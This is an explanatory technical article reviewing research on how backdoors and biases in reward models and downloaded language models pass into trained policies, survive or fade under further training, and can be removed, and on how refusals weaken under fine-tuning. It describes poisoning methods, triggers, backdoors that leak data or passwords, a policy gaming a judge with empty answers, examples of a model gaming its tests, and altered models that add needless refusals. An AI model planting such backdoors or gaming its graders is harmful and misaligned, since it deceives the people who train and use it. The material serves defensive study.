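A reward model affects the policy only through its scores, so the result of perfect training follows from the formula in the first section:

new(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(β · r(y))

As before, β sets how hard training pushes. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, which is the inverse of β here.)

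Suppose the pharmacy assistant starts with a 0.001 probability of giving a certain bad answer. The reward model gives all the other answers the same score and the bad answer a higher one, and the difference multiplied by β is 8. The bad answer's weight becomes 0.001 × e⁸, or about 2.98, while the combined weight of the other answers stays at 0.999. Dividing 2.98 by the total of 3.98 gives the bad answer a new probability of about 75%.

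The result is sensitive to both numbers:

| β × score advantage | Final probability, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Final probability, starting from 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.0007% |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.005% |
| 6 | 28.8% | 0.04% |
| 8 | 74.9% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 2.2% |

A large β can produce an advantage of 8 from a small difference in reward. With β = 10, the bad answer needs to score only 0.8 points higher. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that people choose the bad answer. A mild preference for the bad answer in the reward model can therefore become near-total in the policy if training reaches the optimum.

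A defect in the reward model may never reach the policy, because the policy learns from answers it writes during training and can't learn to give one that never comes up. Suppose the team trains on 10,000 prompts and samples eight answers for each. A bad answer with a probability of 0.001 will turn up about 80 times, which is often enough for training to reinforce it. One with a probability of one in a million probably won't turn up.

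A reward model's hidden preference is much harder to pass to the policy if it depends on a trigger in the prompt. If 1% of the 10,000 prompts contain the trigger, only 800 of the sampled answers respond to those prompts, and a bad answer with a probability of 0.001 will appear among them less than once on average. If no prompt contains the trigger, the hidden preference never affects a score. A team that downloads a backdoored reward model normally supplies its own prompts, so an attack that relies on an obscure phrase would fail.

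If the trigger is instead in the answer, as in the backdoored judges, training would reward the policy for writing the trigger, if the policy ever wrote it by chance. The policy would then acquire a visible habit rather than a backdoor, and the team would have a good chance of noticing it.

### How much of a triggered preference survives

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) measured how much of a backdoor is lost between the reward model and the policy. They added a trigger to some of the prompts in Anthropic's public preference data about harmful requests, and swapped the labels for those prompts so that the harmful answer counted as the better one. They trained reward models from Llama 2, then used them to train Llama 2 policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization, long the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose).

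Corrupting the reward model took much less poisoned data than corrupting the policy. Without poison, the 7B reward model scored the safe answer higher in 73% of test pairs, with or without the trigger. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, or 212 examples, that figure fell to 42.5% with the trigger and was still about 74% without it. The backdoor appeared in the policy only when about 5% of the data was poisoned, in both the 7B and 13B models. Rando and Tramèr tried no amount smaller than 0.5%, so the policy may need more than ten times as much poisoned data as the reward model.

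The reward model hardly changed between 4% and 5% poisoning, favouring the harmful answer in about 70% and 72% of triggered pairs, but only the policy trained at 5% had a working backdoor. More poison also meant more triggered prompts during the policy's training, because Rando and Tramèr used the same prompts in both stages. Training for twice as long produced a backdoor with 3% poison, though a weaker one. Both results fit the explanation that the policy had too few chances to discover the rewarded behaviour at lower poisoning rates, but they don't prove it, since more poison also made the reward model more confident in its wrong choices.

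Once the backdoor took hold, reinforcement learning made the trigger work even on harmful topics that the poisoned examples did not cover. This did not happen when Rando and Tramèr used only supervised training on the same data.

The 5% threshold probably overstates the danger for someone who downloads a reward model. The policy's training prompts contained the trigger only because the policy and reward model shared a dataset. Rando and Tramèr also included the poisoned examples in the supervised training before reinforcement learning, which could have helped the attack, though they say it works without this step.

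A newer experiment comes closer to measuring what fraction of a triggered preference survives in the policy. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) wanted to help outsiders find out whether a company trains on private documents. They planted markers in 1% of the training documents and arranged the feedback so that the reward model would favour an odd stylistic pattern, such as a short string of emoji, whenever a marker was present. They then checked whether the finished policy was more likely to produce the pattern when given a marked document.

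The preference had only a weak effect on the policy. The marker raised the reward model's score for the pattern by 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another. It raised the pattern's log-probability in the policy by about 0.08 and 0.12, which makes the pattern 8% to 13% more likely than before. Chen and colleagues conclude that 17% to 23% of the signal passed to the policy. That ratio is rough because it divides a change in log-probability by a change in score, and the two are comparable only if β is 1. When β is larger than 1, as it usually is, the formula predicts an even bigger effect than 0.48, and training fell further short of the optimum than the ratio suggests.

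Results varied widely between training runs. Chen and colleagues trained 100 policies on each dataset, half with the documents and half without. Some policies trained with the documents showed a clear effect, while others looked the same as policies that had never seen a marked document. The effect disappeared when fewer than 0.1% of the examples had a marker. The models had only 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, and the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made no clear difference.

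### Triggers that occur naturally

An attacker can improve these odds with a trigger that appears in ordinary prompts, such as anger. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) poisoned preference data so that a model would answer violent requests from users who sounded angry, and tested it on angry phrases that were not in the training data.

Most of their experiments used DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, so these results provide little evidence about whether policies inherit defects from reward models. In a smaller set of experiments with PPO and a reward model, a 1% poisoning rate was enough to make the policies give harmful answers to 57% of violent requests with new angry phrases on Gemma 2B and 66% on Llama 3.2 3B. At the same poisoning rate, single-word triggers like those Rando and Tramèr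 used also worked about 62% of the time.

These results may not contradict the 5% threshold, because the two studies differ in several ways. Dutta and colleagues poisoned only violent requests, and Rando and Tramèr had already found that 3% was enough for a backdoor limited to one topic. Rando and Tramèr measured the average score that a clean reward model gave the policy's answers, while Dutta and colleagues counted harmful answers. Dutta and colleagues' models were also weakly aligned and gave harmful answers to 22% to 24% of normal inputs, so part of the 57% to 66% reflects weak refusals rather than the trigger. Both studies poisoned the supervised stage too, which gave the backdoor a second way into the policy. The 5% figure is therefore not a general safety margin, but the newer results don't show that 1% is enough when only the reward model is poisoned.

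Dutta and colleagues also tested Arora and colleagues' merging method as a repair for a Llama 3.2 1B policy trained with DPO. It was the most effective of six defences but reduced the backdoor's success rate only from 79.5% to 53.7%. The near-perfect repair of the grading judge may therefore not carry over to policies.

A whole topic can also be a natural trigger. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a training service that secretly reverses the preference labels for one subject. The reward model then scores that subject wrongly, which changes the optimal policy under it. Any team that trains on the subject will supply the triggering prompts itself. In the pharmacy example, a reward model with a hidden preference for one maker's tablets in answers about back pain would be triggered this way, because customers often ask about back pain.

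Some training uses no reward model and checks answers automatically, as with mathematics problems. This removes one possible source of defects, but it doesn't protect the policy from bad training data. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data was enough to plant a backdoor that bypasses refusals. The attack acts on the policy directly, with no reward model in between to weaken it.

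### Preferences that need no trigger

A general preference in the reward model faces none of these obstacles, because it affects scores throughout training. *BiasReducer* (2026) gives fairly direct evidence that such preferences reach the policy. It edited a reward model built on Mistral 7B to reduce the model's preference for long and flattering answers, then trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B policies with either the original or the edited version. Policies trained with the edited version were less wordy and less sycophantic, with answers of similar quality. Only the reward model differed, so its preferences must have caused at least part of the change.

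In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) came across a more extreme case by accident while training a policy to solve problems. They used the public model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge to compare each answer with a reference solution. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because it had stopped solving the problems and was writing empty opening phrases, which the judge marked as correct. Nobody had planted this flaw in the judge, but the policy learned to exploit it through reinforcement learning.

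In later tests with ten kinds of empty answer on general questions, the same judge accepted 51% on average, and Llama 3 70B accepted 66%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model from the same family as the first judge, accepted 9%, so a larger public judge is not necessarily safer.

The flaw did not pass reliably from one judge to another. An earlier group had fine-tuned the 7B Qwen model on 160,000 verdicts written by the 72B one. The resulting judge accepted only 0.1% of the empty answers on general questions, but around 10% of several kinds of empty answer on a harder set of reasoning questions. The flaw probably carried over only in part because few of the training answers were empty, so there were few bad verdicts to copy. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty answers, labelled as wrong, and trained the same base model again. The new judge accepted no empty answers on general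 questions and at most about 3% on the harder set. It also agreed with human graders about as well as before, so a flaw like this is easy to fix once it has been found.

Scores might also carry traits unrelated to the task, as number sequences do in subliminal learning. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge passed its traits to a neutral student through preference labels alone, though each label contains only one bit. Its main experiments used the judge's token probabilities. Most people instead have judges write out their verdicts, and the paper has only preliminary results for that setup.

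*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether a judge's scores can pass its traits to a student. Two students write lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge with a different favourite animal scores each student's lists. Everything else is the same, so if the students' own preferences come to differ in the direction of their judges' favourites, the scores must be the cause. The paper reports that traits do pass to students this way. In the basic design, the judge and student are copies of one model, which is the condition under which subliminal learning works best. A team whose judge comes from a different model family is therefore probably less exposed.

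### A defect that travels through the preference data

*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) comes closest to studying the whole chain. It starts with a defective policy rather than a defective reward model, and follows the defect through the preference data into a reward model and back into a policy. This matches a common practice in which a team collects preferences by having people compare answers from the model it is about to train.

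Researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B so that, when a prompt contained the common phrase "can you", about half its answers were good and included the word "AI", while the rest were poor and left it out. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When humans ranked the answers, the figures were 36% and 1%.

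Hahm and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers, one with the word "AI" and one without, and it chose the one without 79% of the time. But a reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings chose the one with "AI" 77% of the time. The rankings were based on which answers were better, and the better answers happened to contain "AI" more often.

They then trained several policies with PPO. In the table, "clean" policies are ordinary models for which the word had no connection with quality.

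| Starting policy | Source of the reward model's training data | Answers with the word, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective Qwen2.5 7B | Its own answers | 19.4% | 100% |
| Clean Qwen3 4B | The defective model's answers | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B | The defective model's answers | 11.0% | 15.0% |

The biased reward model alone had a modest effect. It doubled the rate in one clean policy and raised it by four points in the other, which is small enough that chance could explain some of it. The rate rose to 100% only when the starting policy was already defective.

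A clean reward model did not protect that policy either. Hahm and colleagues tested four public reward models, including ones from the Skywork and URM families, and confirmed that all four scored answers containing the word slightly lower than otherwise similar answers without it. They then generated up to 16 answers to each prompt with the defective policy and selected the one a reward model scored highest. The more answers they generated, the more often the selected answer contained the word, because the policy's good answers were the ones that had it. When they used reward models trained on the defective policies' own answers, the same selection method also amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike, and political slants such as militarism.

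Amplification did not require the phrase "can you". A version of the policy that linked the word to quality on every prompt went from 45% to 97% when the reward model chose from 16 answers. The preference data also did not have to come entirely from the defective model. When Hahm and colleagues mixed pairs with the same imbalance into ordinary preference data, 5% was enough to produce about the same amplification.

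None of the defences tested suppressed the word without hurting answer quality. When the weights of several reward models trained with different settings were averaged, the policy's rate of using the word still reached 100%. Merging had removed a backdoor in the grading-judge experiment, but here every reward model had learned the same bias from the same data, so averaging couldn't dilute it. Two other designs held the rate to 59% and 67%, but the policy's answers improved much less. Repeatedly collecting new preferences and retraining the reward model suppressed the word by the fifth round, but quality suffered again.

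Hahm and colleagues built the link between the word and quality deliberately, and they leave open whether such links arise in normal training. But a similar link could easily arise in the pharmacy team's assistant. If the team merged in a Spanish fine-tune that was trained on well-written material from one drug company, the assistant's best answers about pain might also be the ones that recommend that company's tablets. A trustworthy reward model would then reinforce those recommendations, and neither the reward model nor the preference labels would look wrong when tested separately.

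## Does later training remove an inherited backdoor?

Training a downloaded model further on clean data sometimes removes most of a backdoor's effect, but not reliably. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors that still worked more than 90% of the time after clean fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning removed little in either study. Further training can also bring out a defect that the downloaded model didn't show. Several groups have removed backdoors without knowing the trigger, but only with training designed for that purpose.

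### Why clean examples may not touch a backdoor

If none of the fine-tuning examples contains the trigger, the training loss is the same whether or not the model would respond to it, so training doesn't directly discourage the hidden behaviour. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because a model that never encounters its trigger never attempts the harmful behaviour and so never gets a low reward for it.

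A backdoor can still fade as a side effect, because the weights that produce it also do other work. Zhan and colleagues estimate the effect of one clean training step as

change in backdoor loss ≈ −η (b · g)

The backdoor loss is low when the model reliably responds to the trigger as the attacker intended. The vector b contains the slope of that loss for each weight, g contains the slopes of the clean training loss, and η is the learning rate. Suppose a model has two weights, with b = (0, 1) and g = (2, −0.1). Then b · g = −0.1, so a step of clean training raises the backdoor loss by 0.1η and slightly weakens the backdoor. With g = (2, 0), the backdoor would not change, and with g = (2, 0.1), clean training would strengthen it.

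For ordinary backdoors in three coding models, Zhan and colleagues measured a small negative overlap between b and g, which fits the fading they saw. Among variants with similar overlap, the initially weakest backdoor kept a success rate of 23% after fine-tuning, while the initially strongest kept up to 95%. As in the margin example for merging, a strong backdoor can weaken considerably before its success rate falls.

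### Reinforcement learning on clean tasks

The best-known early test is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which included models that wrote vulnerable code when a trigger was present. According to the summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), such behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour). Adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

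Boisvert and colleagues tested agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as a shop's order system. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on customer-service tasks and poisoned 5% of the examples so that a trigger made the agent send private information to an outside server. They then trained the agent on 200 clean tasks with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that compares several attempts at each task and reinforces the better ones. They rewarded only task completion.

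| Passes over the 200 tasks | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| 1 | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent got better at its tasks but kept leaking data. Including the trigger in the training tasks might not have helped, because an agent that leaks the data and then finishes the task still earns the full reward. In a separate web-browsing test, Boisvert and colleagues used a trigger that sent the agent to an attacker's website, and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A reward for completing tasks would probably discourage a backdoor that interferes with the work in this way, provided the trigger appeared during training.

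Two hundred tasks is a fairly short training run, so this experiment alone can't show that reinforcement learning never removes a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues used 1,600 tasks and got a similar result, as the next table shows.

### How much fades under ordinary fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three of Alibaba's Qwen coding models. When a model working as an agent encountered a particular comment in the code, it uploaded a file of passwords and access keys. The researchers then trained the models further, as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples and 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They repeated this with versions they had altered before release to make the backdoor last. All figures are attack success rates on 100 prompts containing the trigger.

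| | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary backdoor | 8% | 7% |
| 7B, ordinary backdoor | 20% | 20% |
| 30B, ordinary backdoor | 7% | 8% |
| 3B, backdoor made to last | 21% | 22% |
| 7B, backdoor made to last | 74% | 76% |
| 30B, backdoor made to last | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoors all started at 100%, so fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the removal. Reinforcement learning may have removed less partly because it used a learning rate 100 times smaller and a twentieth as many steps, so it probably changed the weights much less. In a few cases it strengthened the backdoor. In an earlier version of the experiment that divided the data differently, the 7B model's backdoor rose from 51% to 70% during reinforcement learning when the trigger came early in the task. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether the increase would happen again.

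Developers would probably have noticed something wrong with the 30B model before any of this, because the original solved 101 of 300 programming problems and the backdoored one solved 20. The smaller models were nearly useless at these problems even without the backdoor, so their scores could not fall much.

More training on the same data soon helped very little. Another 3,100 steps lowered the 7B model's backdoor rate from 20% to 17%, and 800 more lowered it to 16%. When the researchers switched to examples the model hadn't seen, the rate fell to 2%. A model that already fits its training data gets only small corrections from it, which may be why new data worked better. But the run on new data was also longer and used failed attempts at tasks rather than successful ones, so the new data may not account for the whole difference.

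Boisvert and colleagues saw far less fading. Their backdoored customer-service agent still had an attack success rate above 90% after fine-tuning on up to 5,000 clean examples, though only 70 of those examples were customer-service tasks and the rest were general tool use. A web-browsing agent stayed at 100% even when they retrained it on a clean version of the dataset they had poisoned. They had planted the first backdoor with 50% poisoned data and the second with 25%, which probably made both unusually strong.

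Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, found that later training largely removed some backdoors but not others in small models that labelled film reviews. Clean fine-tuning on the same task reduced the success rate of an ordinary rare-word backdoor from 87% to 4% on Llama 3.2 1B and from 46% to 0% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but only from 100% to 70% on Qwen 2.5 0.5B. A backdoor designed to last stayed at 100% on all three, and at 99% or 100% after more training on mathematics and programming.

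In that last stage, the simulated user mixed some film reviews back in so the model wouldn't forget how to label them. Without the reviews, the lasting backdoor fell to 67% on the 1.5B model, but accuracy on the reviews was also lower, at 81% rather than 88%. A developer who tries to preserve a model's existing skills may therefore also preserve its backdoor.

Training on an unrelated task can also leave a backdoor partly intact. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a prompt of a certain length made the model reveal its system prompt. After the model was fine-tuned to sort news articles, prompts of that length still made it do this about 40% of the time, and it sorted the articles as accurately as a model fine-tuned from clean weights.

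### Defects that appear after fine-tuning

Some altered models become dangerous only when someone merges or fine-tunes them. In *Watch Your Steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) altered small open-weight models so that they looked normal when published but misbehaved after users fine-tuned them on harmless public data. They tested three behaviours: mentioning a fast-food brand in unrelated answers, answering harmful requests, and refusing reasonable ones. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on four kinds of data, with the rate for a comparable unaltered model in brackets.

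| | Before | General instructions | Programming | Mathematics | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% (0%) | 0.6% (0%) | 47.2% (0%) | 65.3% (0%) | 43.8% (0%) |
| Harmful answers, Llama 3.2 3B | 3.1% (4.4%) | 55.5% (11.0%) | 89.9% (42.7%) | 94.7% (24.2%) | 92.1% (22.5%) |
| Needless refusals, Phi-2 | 4.6% (2.6%) | 6.0% (5.6%) | 8.7% (0.5%) | 21.7% (6.3%) | not tested |

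The unaltered Llama model also lost some of its refusals, a common side effect of fine-tuning (see the next section), but the altered model lost far more. The defect was weakest when the user's data contained examples of the opposite behavior. General instruction data, which consists of ordinary helpful answers without advertisements or excuses, almost completely suppressed the advertising.

Gloaguen and colleagues' figures only partly support their claim that the effect is robust to the user's choice of training method. In repeated tests of the advertising behaviour on Llama 3.2 1B, training all the weights produced it in 13% to 44% of answers, depending on the data. With a low-rank adapter, the range was 0.2% to 8.8%. Logit distillation gave 7% to 17%, and DPO gave 12%. A learning rate five times smaller than the main one gave less than 5%. Still, an attacker may be satisfied if the defect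 appears for some of a popular model's many users.

These defects need no trigger, so they are easier to find than a backdoor if a team tests at the right time. The pharmacy team could download a model that passes every safety test, fine-tune it on medical questions and ship it without noticing that it now answers harmful requests. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend testing again after fine-tuning, and report that the behaviour emerges within a few hundred steps. The largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters, and they don't know how well the attack would work on bigger ones.

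### Clean data that completes a backdoor

In several experiments in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that mixing bad data with plenty of good data strengthened the bad data's effect. They told a Qwen3 8B teacher to answer only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A student trained on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German, with or without the name.

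The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A student trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps still gave 0%, so longer training doesn't explain the difference. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones gave at most 4%.

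Clarke and colleagues explain this as a problem of credit. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so the student can attribute the teacher's German habit to either. The task is the larger feature, and training links the habit mostly to that. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, which leaves the name as the explanation. They express the idea as

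L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q·n))

where L is the share of the teacher's habit that appears when a chat prompt contains the name, p is the number of poisoned examples and n the number of clean ones. The similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one is q, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c measure how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the name. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 3%. Adding 1,000 closely matching clean examples gives 37%, and adding 100,000 gives 76%. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% however much there is.

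The experiments mostly agree with the formula. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions brought the German answers back to 0%. The effect also appeared when students learned outdated bird names from an old book, so it doesn't depend on subliminal learning. With clean, modern bird names added, a Qwen student talked like someone from the 19th century in 71.9% of its answers to Michael, up from 8.1%. But the formula can't explain why a Gemma model learned the German habit from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean data.

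The effect on misaligned behaviour was much smaller. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the tests it was graded on, under a system prompt that instructed it to. After training on these examples alone, Qwen gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. The 6.7% and 15.7% figures are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they somewhat overstate what a user would get.

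In all these experiments, the clean and poisoned examples were in the same training set. Clarke and colleagues did not test clean fine-tuning of an already poisoned model, so their work doesn't show that a team's later training would create a backdoor in a downloaded model. It applies more directly to a team that mixes a stranger's dataset with its own, or distils from several teachers. If the pharmacy team took its Spanish training answers from one model and its English ones from another, the new model could reproduce the Spanish teacher's faults only in Spanish, where tests in English would not reveal them.

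They also describe related work in which the clean training did come later. A model that was misaligned on all kinds of prompts was fine-tuned further on helpful and harmless examples. It then behaved well on ordinary prompts but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled its original training data, so a defect that had been obvious now appeared only with a trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

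A team that knows the trigger can train the model to ignore it by pairing prompts that contain the trigger with normal answers. If the trigger is unknown, the team could try merging the model with clean ones, but this is unreliable against a prepared attacker. Since 2025, several groups have worked on planting a second backdoor with a known trigger, then training the model to ignore that trigger in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears too.

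*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect that removing one backdoor can also suppress others. The researchers put up to eight backdoors into each of six models and trained each model to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French, as did removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. The same amount of training on ordinary text without triggers left every backdoor intact, so the removal training must have caused the effect. But two backdoors that made the model write a fixed sentence still worked almost every time after the researchers removed other kinds of backdoors.

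In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) found that planting and then removing a known backdoor substantially weakened an unknown one in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models and kept the models useful, but the defender had to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. The method seems to work because different backdoors use some of the same internal mechanisms. The researchers compared how different triggers changed a model's internal activity when they all made it answer harmful requests. In the middle and later layers, the changes had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, and 0.6 to 0.8 even between a code word and an old-fashioned writing style.

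Huang and colleagues dropped that condition. Their defender knew neither the trigger nor the harmful action, and treated the model by planting a second, unrelated backdoor. Across 115 experiments on agents built from Qwen3 8B, this step alone erased the first backdoor about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the old trigger still worked but now set off the defender's response, which is a good reason to make that response harmless.

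The second step removed most of what was left. After the model was trained to continue its task when it saw the defender's trigger, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time in 21 of 22 runs. Training it to announce the trigger and decline achieved this in only 14 of 18. When one model had several hidden backdoors, they were harder to erase by planting the defender's backdoor alone, but the two steps together still removed 19 of 21.

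Huang and colleagues also looked inside one treated model and found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers, though the model behaved normally. Nobody has shown whether later fine-tuning could revive a backdoor from such traces. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1% attack success after a similar treatment that needs no knowledge of the trigger or the response. However, the method's first step, checking whether a model needs treatment, requires a clean model for comparison, which a team with a suspicious download may not have.

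All four groups ran their main tests on ordinary backdoors, not on ones designed to persist like those of Zhan and colleagues or Cui and colleagues. The fixed-sentence result also suggests that an attacker could evade the defence by choosing a behaviour unlike the one the defender plants. The pharmacy team would also have no direct way to confirm that the inherited backdoor was gone. The researchers could test the original trigger because they had chosen it, but the team could only check that its own planted trigger had stopped working.

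## How do refusals weaken as models are fine-tuned and merged?

A model can lose its refusals even when no one is attacking it. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 100 harmless examples, and its harmful compliance rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Training a low-rank adapter on the same number of examples did no such damage. Merging seems to preserve refusals if every model in the merge has had safety training, but it can weaken safety quickly if one has not. The size of the loss is often uncertain, because a damaged model may answer harmful requests with useless text that an automated judge wrongly classifies as compliance.

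### One hundred harmless examples

Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In September 2026, Guo and colleagues showed that this takes little data. They trained models for five passes over examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, then tested them on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test where guessing gives about 25%.

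| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, harmful compliance | Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful compliance | Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| 100 examples, adapter | 2.4% | 68.2% | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| 5,000 examples, adapter | 44.8% | 65.3% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

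Extra safety training before fine-tuning did not prevent the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues trained Llama on either 256 or about 10,000 additional examples of refusals, which reduced harmful compliance to 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, harmful compliance rose to 85.7% with the smaller set of refusals and 59.6% with the larger one.

Other recently learned skills declined less. When Llama was trained on science questions and then on the same kind of harmless examples, its science accuracy fell from 90.9% to 77.4%. Its score for recalling news articles fell from 46.2% to 39.8%. Qwen's drops were smaller, from 96.1% to 91.4% on science and from 39.4% to 37.9% on news recall.

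Guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, so percentage-point drops in MMLU scores and refusal rates are hard to compare. Llama lost about 74% of its refusals and 31% of its MMLU score above guessing. Qwen lost 61% of its refusals and 9% of its MMLU score above guessing. Both models lost a larger share of their refusals than of their general ability, but Qwen is the clearer example because its general ability fell less.

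### Why refusals break so easily

Whether a model refuses often depends on the first few words of its answer. Suppose that, for some harmful request, "I'm sorry" has a score of 14 and "Sure" has a score of 12. If these are the only two possible openings, the model refuses 88% of the time, because 1 / (1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. Fine-tuning on harmless examples with helpful answers raises the scores of helpful openings. If "Sure" gains 3 points on all prompts, the model refuses only 27% of the time. It may still recognise harmful requests, and nothing in this training pushes it to lose its scientific knowledge.

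Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they checked which words the model favoured at each layer. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger. They conclude that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the link between recognising harm and refusing but leaves the recognition mostly intact.

The best evidence for this account is that refusals were easy to restore. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights, cut harmful compliance from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with the most extra safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9in the one with less. Ten safety examples were enough to bring harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000.

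The evidence about where in the network the damage occurs is weaker. Copying the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. But only the conversion to word scores comes after the last layer, so this copy was almost certain to reproduce the safe model's first word. The researchers also report that refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in one part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 times for the science skill. They calculated this from the slope of the refusal's log-probability, which tends to be steeper when a model assigns refusal a low probability. The greater sensitivity may therefore be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause.

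Guo and colleagues found that choosing fine-tuning examples carefully reduced the loss of refusals but did not prevent it. They were testing an older explanation, that a few examples pull the weights in a direction that conflicts with safety training. When they chose the 100 examples that conflicted least, harmful compliance in the original Llama model still reached 52.7% with one selection method and 66.7% with another, compared with 76.2% for random examples.

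*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) instead describes the problem as catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. The two accounts are compatible. Quick recovery doesn't rule out forgetting, because networks often relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Guo and colleagues themselves think forgetting takes over in longer training runs.

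The forgetting account also suggests a remedy. Before fine-tuning, the developer saves a set of harmful requests x along with the safe model's raw token scores z for its refusals. Training then minimises

loss on the new task + λ · ‖f(x) − z‖²

where f(x) is the current model's scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the old ones. Alssum and colleagues report that this method gave the best balance of safety and usefulness among those they tried, on three tasks and three model families. The pharmacy team could use it without anyone else's help, since it has the starting model and can save the scores itself.

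### Teaching a model to stop refusing harmless requests

Fine-tuning on harmless requests can be riskier if the model initially refuses them. Suppose the pharmacy assistant won't tell customers the maximum safe dose of a common painkiller. Customers complain, so the team fine-tunes the assistant on good answers to such questions. This trains the assistant to answer where it used to refuse, and it may start answering harmful requests too.

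*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) found that training on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests under two conditions: the model must initially refuse a large share of the examples, and the examples must not share an obvious surface feature that the model can learn to ignore. Llama 3.1 8B initially refused more than 90% of the examples in each of two harmless datasets. It complied with 5% of harmful requests after training on the dataset with such a feature, and with 69% after training on the one without. A third dataset also lacked the feature, but the model had initially refused only a third of its examples, and after training it complied with 11% of harmful requests.

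Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as compliance. They also designed the data to bring out the effect, so the results don't show how often a real attempt to reduce needless refusals would cause it. But such attempts are common, so a team that makes one should repeat its tests on harmful requests afterward.

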